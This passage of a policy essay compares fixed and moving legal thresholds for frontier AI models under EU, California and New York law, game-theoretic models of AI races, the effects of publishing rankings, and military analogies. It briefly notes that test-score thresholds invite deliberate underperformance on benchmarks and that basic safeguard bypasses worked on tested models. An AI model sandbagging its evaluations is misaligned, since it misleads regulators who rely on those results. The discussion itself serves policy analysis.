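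Only a ceiling on total risk deals with the accumulation directly. With a ceiling five points above the starting level, the first five models in the table would pass and the sixth would not. The sixth developer would have reason to complain, because its model adds no more risk than each of the others did. If it released the model anyway, a careful company could not bring the total back down by itself, but it could still apply a marginal test and release only models that added practically nothing to the total.

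Risk limits are easier to apply to nuclear plants than to AI models. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Because plants are few and each needs a licence, a limit per plant also controls the total risk. AI developers release models far more often, and estimates of the risk are much less reliable, so a workable ceiling would probably have to limit capability instead of risk.

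OpenAI proposed shared limits of this kind at the end of November 2026. According to InfoCom, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed a set level of capability, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. Careful companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, a developer that ignored them could still give every other company a reason to lower its safeguards.

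## Should legal thresholds be fixed or move with the most advanced models?

A law can bind careless developers as well as careful ones, but legislators must first define which models it covers. The European Union does so partly by comparing models with one another, while California and New York use fixed figures.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines in relative terms, as capabilities at least equal to those of the "most advanced" models of this kind. Article 51 adds a fixed test. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 operations.

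California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's original RAISE Act of December 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It replaces the cost test with a $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

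### The fixed rules also move

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 training operations can try to avoid extra duties by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and must meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. It can't avoid them by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission classifies the model before considering how well the developer controls it.

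The gap between the EU's fixed compute threshold and the most advanced models has widened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about twice the threshold, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, released in February 2025. A model just above the threshold used about half as much compute as the leading model in 2023, but only about a fiftieth as much two years later. Its developer would now have a much better case for an exemption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", so it should eventually follow the most advanced models.

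California's threshold of 10^26 may also change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department can only advise the legislature, which would have to make any change itself.

### How many models would each rule cover?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds and how many would come within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. They projected the total computing power used for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models following the 2017–2023 pattern. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

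| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because it counts only each year's new models. Subtracting one year's median from the next suggests that about 48 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028, compared with 15 under the moving rule. That gap is much smaller than 165 against 15. The moving rule would keep a regulator's workload steady only if older models dropped out. If every model stayed covered once it qualified, about 60 models would accumulate under the moving rule between 2025 and 2028, and about 140 under the 10^25 rule.

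The forecast for 10^25 looked reasonable in its first months. Epoch AI had counted 24 such models by the end of 2024 and 33 by about the middle of 2025. At that pace there would have been about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. The true number may have been higher, because Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25. Its list stops in mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecast for 2026. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give a better count of the models the EU regulates.

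Epoch AI forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data. Epoch AI also expected more than 200 such models by the start of 2030.

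It is less certain that a moving threshold would cover a steady number of models, because that depends on how many developers can afford to train models almost as large as the leader's. Epoch AI's median forecast was 11 such models in 2030, but its scenarios ranged from 3 to 56.

### Which rule catches dangerous models?

A threshold that moves with the most advanced models can stop covering a model that is as dangerous as ever. Suppose a law had covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. By Epoch AI's estimates, the release of Grok-3 would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^24 operations to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have dropped below it, although neither had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released later the same month, would never have been covered.

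The same problem arises if the law compares models' capabilities instead of their compute. Kimi K3 was far behind the US leaders in cyber when it completed its simulated attack, so a rule that covered only the leaders would have left it out. The AI Act's test is based on general capabilities, so it could still cover a model like K3. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which are judged against the most advanced models, so a model that falls far enough behind can legally stop posing a systemic risk even though it is no safer than before.

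A fixed compute figure has a different weakness, which is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. DeepSeek-V2 performed on benchmarks like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's method. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take 10^24 after two and a half years. The EU's presumption would then no longer apply to a new model with the same abilities.

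Regulators therefore have to decide whether the compute figure should keep covering the same level of capability, which would mean lowering it as training methods improve, or only the leaders, which would mean raising it as the largest models grow. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and cheaper hardware as reasons to amend the figure, but its goal of reflecting the state of the art points towards raising it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) suggest a sensible compromise in which high compute can place a model in a stricter category, but low compute can never prove that a model belongs in a looser one.

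In SB 53's findings, California's legislators aim to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which suggests that, at least in cyber, that legislation will soon be needed.

Once SB 53 covers a model, however, the law defines catastrophic risk in mostly absolute terms, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion for dangerous advice just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

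### Measuring "most advanced" with tests

The Commission can also adopt benchmarks for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how this could work. Evaluators would run each model on several benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, then combine the scores using weights from principal component analysis. This statistical method finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. A model would qualify if its combined score reached that of a reference model. To save effort, evaluators could stop early if a model did badly on individual benchmarks.

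Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as their example but leave the choice of reference model to the regulator. They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and models every six months. How far the threshold moves at each update would matter more than the statistics. If the regulator always chose the best model available on the day of the update, a developer four months behind would match the reference only if it released its model in the last two months of the period, and a developer eight months behind would never match it. The threshold would cover both if the reference model were always a year old at the update. But a year is the right margin only if models more than a year behind the leader are safe enough to leave out, which the regulator can't determine from a ranking.

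A threshold based on test scores also gives developers a reason to make their models do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against this, and suggest private benchmarks to guard against contamination. A compute threshold avoids both problems, though a developer could still misreport its compute.

### Who bears the burden?

A fixed threshold affects fewer companies than the number of models suggests. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Most of the others came from large companies such as Meta, NVIDIA and Huawei. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will also cross the threshold, but legislators can protect them without exempting their models from the law.

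A revenue test does this better than New York's original cost test because it doesn't depend on the price of computing. Under the cost test, if that price halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered, even if it produced the same model. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only larger developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The disadvantage is that a small company's model can be just as dangerous, so the public could get less information about the developers that have fewer resources for safety.

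The EU instead reduces some of the work for models that resemble ones already judged safe. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that they may use other adequate means. The Code's safety chapter lets developers do less work on a given risk if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two.

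It then has to show that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, scores no higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, and has no known differences likely to increase the risk. If it succeeds, it can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

This comparison is much safer than the clauses that let companies weaken their safeguards after a rival's release, because the reference model must be acceptable, not just available. Developers must also know the reference model well, which rules out most rivals' closed models, so they will usually compare a model with their own earlier ones. The benchmarks are the weak point, since a saturated test could fail to show a large increase in danger.

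### Knowing in advance

Developers can most easily predict whether a model will cross a legal threshold when that threshold is a fixed amount of compute. They plan their computing before training starts, and the European Commission expects them to estimate the total then and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. They can't predict whether the finished model will be among the most advanced, because that depends on what rivals release in the meantime. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the criteria for contesting the presumption that applies above the compute threshold are qualitative and leave the Commission broad discretion.

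A moving compute threshold could be more predictable if regulators announced it in advance. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would reset every three months, based on the largest model at that time. Developers would know the threshold for the current period but might not know which threshold would apply to a training run that lasted longer. Regulators would also need to know how much compute the largest model used, which its developer may keep secret.

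Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model crosses even a fixed compute threshold. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models for which it knew the true figure, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Regulators therefore need developers' own training records, whether the threshold is fixed or moves.

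A fixed figure is the better way to decide which developers must report to a regulator, because developers can calculate before training whether they will reach it. It shouldn't rise just because larger models appear. A developer that wants an exemption should have to show, using tests like those in company safety policies, that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, rather than that other models have overtaken it. The AI Act's definition makes this hard to require in full, but the Commission could decline to raise the level for "most advanced" while models at the old level remain dangerous, because its guidelines say that level is expected to change as capabilities increase "and risks evolve".

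## Does publishing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

Published comparisons of AI models may change how much risk developers and governments take. A company that learns a rival is close behind might cut its safety testing to stay ahead, while one that learns it has a long lead might take more care. In mathematical models of races, publishing the competitors' positions can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how close the competitors are, how hostile they are to each other, and how much the outcome depends on luck.

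### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which also appeared in a journal in 2016, works as follows:

1. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
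3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't mind losing and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

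Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can afford the level of safety that makes the two equal:

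s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe. When two teams know only their own capabilities, a team with capability x chooses a safety of x / (1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. More capable teams then take more care, because they are likely to win anyway.

### A close race and a wide lead

Suppose there are two teams, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and enmity is 0.5. The table shows the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams.

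| | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if both are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close race, both strong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| Wide lead | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| Close race, both weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87% | 80% |

The leader is equally capable in the first two rows, so if it can't see its rival, it takes the same precautions in both. Publication doubles the risk when the rival is close and removes it when the rival is far behind.

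Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public, so publication lowers the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, precautions have less effect on who wins. The average risks fall to 19% and 23% respectively, so publication slightly raises the risk. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Once capabilities are public, any two closely matched teams are dangerous, however strong they are.

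Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result as showing that more information increases the danger. In their model, the race is indeed safest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. But they acknowledge that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. No policy on publishing results could create the safest condition, because companies can test their own models.

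The results also depend on strong assumptions: the race has a single finish, the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, each team chooses its level of safety once, and no regulator or agreement restrains the teams.

### When luck can decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete, and a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

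e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, the winner is random, and as m grows, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule. If two states are evenly matched and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, and to 65% when m is 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, publishing becomes the riskier option at m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is. In less decisive races, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so publication mostly helps by showing weak states that they are far behind. Even in very decisive races, the harm from publication may be small. If the higher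 score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in this example, with or without publication.

It is hard to say how decisive AI development is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, as new AI models usually do. But small leads in AI don't last. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking within about two months, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Competitors' beliefs about this may matter as much as the truth, so confident claims that the next model will decide the race could make it more dangerous.

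Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the US that its rival was ahead but close. President Eisenhower had treated the speed of the US satellite programme as a low priority but now raised it, and the US reached orbit four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December. By contrast, most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. The other two cases are the US missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed mistaken estimates of Soviet strength, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which prompted no race.

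The cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. South Africa fits awkwardly, since the researchers class it as a race with a small gap even though its programme was never close to those of the two superpowers it was hiding from.

A wide lead may make a race more dangerous if the rivals are bitter enemies. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high. Publishing a large US lead could therefore calm a commercial rival but alarm a government that expects the winner to dominate it.

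### Information that helps rivals slow down

These models leave out agreements, which give rivals a different reason to want information about one another, because a company that slows down needs to know whether the others have too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

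In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can hold their capabilities to the pace of safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly speeds up to full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. A longer delay makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

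Shortening the delay matters when the danger is intermediate. If the danger is low enough, the firms race however quickly they can see each other's work, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. To increase transparency, Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on models before deployment.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which each firm can stop permanently but isn't sure that its rival is rational enough to stop as well. They find that with very slow detection, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can help, but at moderate levels of trust it can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

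A firm in these agreements needs to know whether its rival has sped up or stopped, which a ranking doesn't show well. Two firms could stay tied in every published ranking whether both were racing or both were keeping to a safe pace.

Keeping rankings secret would also leave other reasons to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the contest from the effects of valuing early profits over later ones and of ignoring harm to others. Secrecy could reduce only the effect of the contest.

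### What officials did with the gap

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is an early example of a smaller gap causing a strong reaction. It was cheaper than similar US models and upset stock markets around the world. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that large US technology companies briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Investors were reacting to what R1 meant for those companies' profits, so the losses don't show how carefully anyone tested their next model.

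Kimi K3 drew a more political response. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the day after the model's release in July 2026, White House adviser David Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about US regulation. NDTV likewise reports that he used the model to argue against slowing AI development with excessive rules. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* mentions a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to US companies because it strengthened their case against regulation.

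About a week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment, which put K3 far behind the US leaders in cyber. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the assessment and that Sacks said the panic over K3 should stop. Sacks said that US models were still ahead, and that counting unreleased models made the gap even larger. He credited President Trump's light regulation and said the US would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules.

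Sacks had thus used both a small gap and a large one to argue for the same policy. His position is not strictly contradictory, since someone could believe that regulation would make the US lose a race it was winning. But his use of both gaps suggests that a more accurate figure would not have changed his advice. He also treated the assessment as proof of a general lead, although it covered only hacking.

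Other officials wanted to act against the Chinese developers. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese firms of copying US models. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) lists three questions facing US policymakers, none of them about safety testing: how tightly to control access to the best US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and how to spread US technology abroad.

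All this evidence concerns rhetoric and doesn't show that publishing a gap led any company to spend less on safety or test a model for less time. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing companies' testing times before and after a surprising result, though they would have to account for everything else that changed at the same time.

The race models also suggest that officials were watching the wrong gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the leader's distance from whoever is second. When K3 was third in Artificial Analysis's ranking, the two models above it came from Anthropic and OpenAI. If competitive pressure was making either company careless, it probably came from the other one. Such pressure is more likely with more teams, because the average lead shrinks. In the model, it is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with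 five.

### Withholding names, rankings or results

In May 2024, UK AISI published test results for five models under colour names, without identifying their developers. Readers could still learn that basic techniques for bypassing safeguards worked on all five. But a customer couldn't use the results to choose a safer model, and the public couldn't press any particular company to improve.

Removing names also hides less from competitors than from everyone else. A developer can often recognise its own model from its scores, especially if it has run similar tests, and can then see how far ahead or behind the others are without knowing who they are. Removing names does make it harder for politicians to present the results as a contest between countries.

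An evaluator could instead publish only the best score at each date, as a trend. A follower could still compare its own model with the trend to see how far behind it was, but the leader would know only that it was first. In a close race, not knowing how near its rival was might keep the leader from cutting extra corners, though neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse a case where only one side knows the gap.

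Leaving out rankings won't stop rivals from feeling threatened, either. ABC News reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT when he warned that AI could make it easier to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. His concern was about what US models can do, and an absolute result could provoke that concern as easily as a ranking could.

Evaluators could also give the results only to governments. Officials could then prepare for dangerous capabilities without telling every developer where it stood. This works best when the race is between domestic companies and the government oversees it. In a race between countries, the government is a competitor, and a confidential report that a rival has almost caught up could alarm it as much as a public one.

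Confidential results are also easy to misuse, because outsiders can't check what officials say about them. For example, readers can check Sacks's account of K3 against the published assessment, but not his claim about the laboratories' unreleased models.

A report that only a government reads may not help rivals slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm hesitates to speed up because its rival would find out and speed up too. If the rival never sees the report, this deterrent disappears unless the government punishes firms that speed up. An embedded evaluator could solve the problem by telling each firm only whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace. Each firm could then follow the model's strategy of holding back as long as it sees no sign that its rival has sped up, without learning who was ahead.

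### What fills the silence

If public institutes stopped publishing comparisons, developers would still advertise their models, and leaderboards would still rank them. The choice is often between an official estimate and a developer's own, whereas the race models compare accurate information with none. Without CAISI's tests, for example, there would have been less evidence against DeepSeek's claim, reported by The Decoder, that V4 Pro was roughly level with the leading US models.

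In the week before the official assessment of K3, people were guessing how close it was to the leading models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the US lead gone and said K3 had caught up with models that were at the frontier only weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* called the size of the gap unclear. It quoted Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, who put K3 level in coding with the best public models from the first quarter of the year, which would make it roughly four to six months behind. The assessment showed that K3 was still far behind the leaders in at least one dangerous skill, but it didn't settle the size of the overall gap.

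Mistaken fear of a close rival can make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.6 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80% instead of zero. The best-known real case is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done "nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

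The opposite mistake, overestimating the lead, can make the race safer. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead but believes it is 0.6 ahead, it takes full precautions. A follower that knows the true positions can then overtake it with a safety level just below 0.9. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with 80% if both had known how close they were.

The case for publishing is therefore strongest when rumour makes rivals look closer than they are, as it did with K3 in cyber. It is weaker when two developers really are level, because an accurate comparison would confirm their fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to learn the true gap when the race is closest.

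## What do comparisons with military power teach, and where do they mislead?

In a battle between armies with guns, relative numbers can decide almost everything. But a country that can destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons may gain little from having more warheads than the attacker. People who call AI development an arms race usually assume that being ahead is what matters, but military planners haven't always thought so.

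### Numbers in battle

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) worked out how losses depend on numbers. In a fight with swords, each soldier faces about one enemy at a time, so extra soldiers mostly wait their turn. With guns, many soldiers can fire at the same target, and a force loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting. For a Blue force of b soldiers and a Red force of r,

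db/dt = −c·r

dr/dt = −k·b

Here c is the rate at which each Red soldier puts Blue soldiers out of action, and k is the same rate for Blue. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k·b² − c·r² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore each soldier's effectiveness times the square of the number of soldiers. An army outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to have an even chance.

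Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 500 equally effective Red soldiers. Since 1,000² − 500² is 750,000, Blue has about 866 soldiers left when the last Red soldier falls, a loss of about 134. If another 500 Red soldiers then arrive, Blue beats them too, and its total losses rise to about 293. Had all 1,000 Red soldiers fought together, the two sides would have been evenly matched.

Knowing only that Blue has 1,000 soldiers doesn't help predict the winner, because the same force would lose badly to 2,000. The ratio between the two forces also determines what proportion of its soldiers Blue loses. Blue would lose 13% with 10,000 soldiers against 5,000, just as it did with 1,000 against 500.

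Lanchester acknowledged that morale and leadership could change the result of a real battle. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) studied air campaigns including the Battle of Britain and found that attack and defence follow different rules. Defenders can do well without large numbers if they deter several attackers at once.

Lanchester's square law comes closest to applying to AI when machines fight each other. If one country's software makes each of its drones twice as effective, but its rival has twice as many drones, the first country's strength is 2 × 1² = 2 and the rival's is 1 × 2² = 4, so the country with the worse software should win. The law supports reporting relative results when two forces would fight directly, as long as the comparison includes the number of machines on each side. It doesn't apply when a terrorist asks a model for advice,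 because the model isn't fighting a rival model.

### A ratio fixed by treaty

Navies compared their strength in peacetime too. From 1889, Britain aimed to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five countries agreed on limits that set their relative strength. The treaty allowed the US and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

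Japan's naval leaders had wanted 70% of the US tonnage and got 60%. If the ships were equally good and both fleets fought at full strength, the square law would give Japan 49% of US fighting strength with 70% of the tonnage and 36% with 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the US and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to bring their full fleets against Japan.

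The agreement centered on the ratio, which let all the countries save money by building less without changing their ranking. They could also check on one another, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build more of them until a second treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

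A similar treaty on AI capability would be much harder to check. Sarah Kreps writes that AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, because the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civil and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

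A benchmark score would be a particularly bad substitute for tonnage in an arms treaty, because a country could meet a limit by making its model do badly on the test. A ratio such as 5 to 3 would also be meaningless on a scale like CAISI's, which has no natural zero.

Computing capacity is a better candidate for counting. Miles Brundage notes in the same collection that chips can perform only a finite number of operations and that few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore try to account for all but a small part of a country's capacity. Developers could still compete through better algorithms, much as the navies competed in cruisers. The naval analogy supports publishing relative results if countries have agreed to fix their relative standing and can count what they are comparing. They might be able to count chips, but they have no such agreement.

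### When more weapons add little

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that nuclear weapons had made numerical superiority less important. If 2,000 bombs would destroy a rival's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000.

By the end of his term, Robert McNamara, US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, considered the US nuclear force sufficient if, after a surprise attack, it could still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His department's estimates showed that the effect of extra weapons diminished quickly.

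| One-megaton warheads that reach their targets | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

An attack with 1,600 warheads would have destroyed one percentage point more of the target country's industry than an attack with 400. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that a country with the larger arsenal gains little from it as long as it can't protect its own cities.

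A rival's strength still affects whether a country meets an absolute standard. Suppose a country needs 400 warheads to survive an attack and reach their targets. If it has 1,000 and 40% would do so, it has enough. If its rival's missiles become more accurate and that share falls to 20%, the country still needs 400 to reach their targets, but it now has to have 2,000 warheads or a better way to protect them.

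Matthew Kroenig disputes the claim that nuclear superiority is pointless. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he argues that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore take more risks in a crisis. He analysed 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted. His dataset has 52 entries, but it lists each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so it contains fewer than 52 independent observations.

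Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up, and found that nuclear states were no more successful than others. They argue that nuclear weapons are useful for defense but not for coercion, because the consequences of carrying out the threat would be too severe for the country making it.

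The two studies address different questions, since many of the threats in the second were against countries without nuclear weapons. They also can't easily settle what happened in any one case. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US had about 17 times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, by McNamara's later count, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kroenig sees this as evidence that superiority helped. McNamara thought the ratio had mattered little, because even a few Soviet warheads could have destroyed American cities.

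James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, sides with Jervis. He compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and strength decide the winner. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea's population is 7% of the US population and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if Kroenig is right about bargaining, a larger arsenal doesn't remove that danger.

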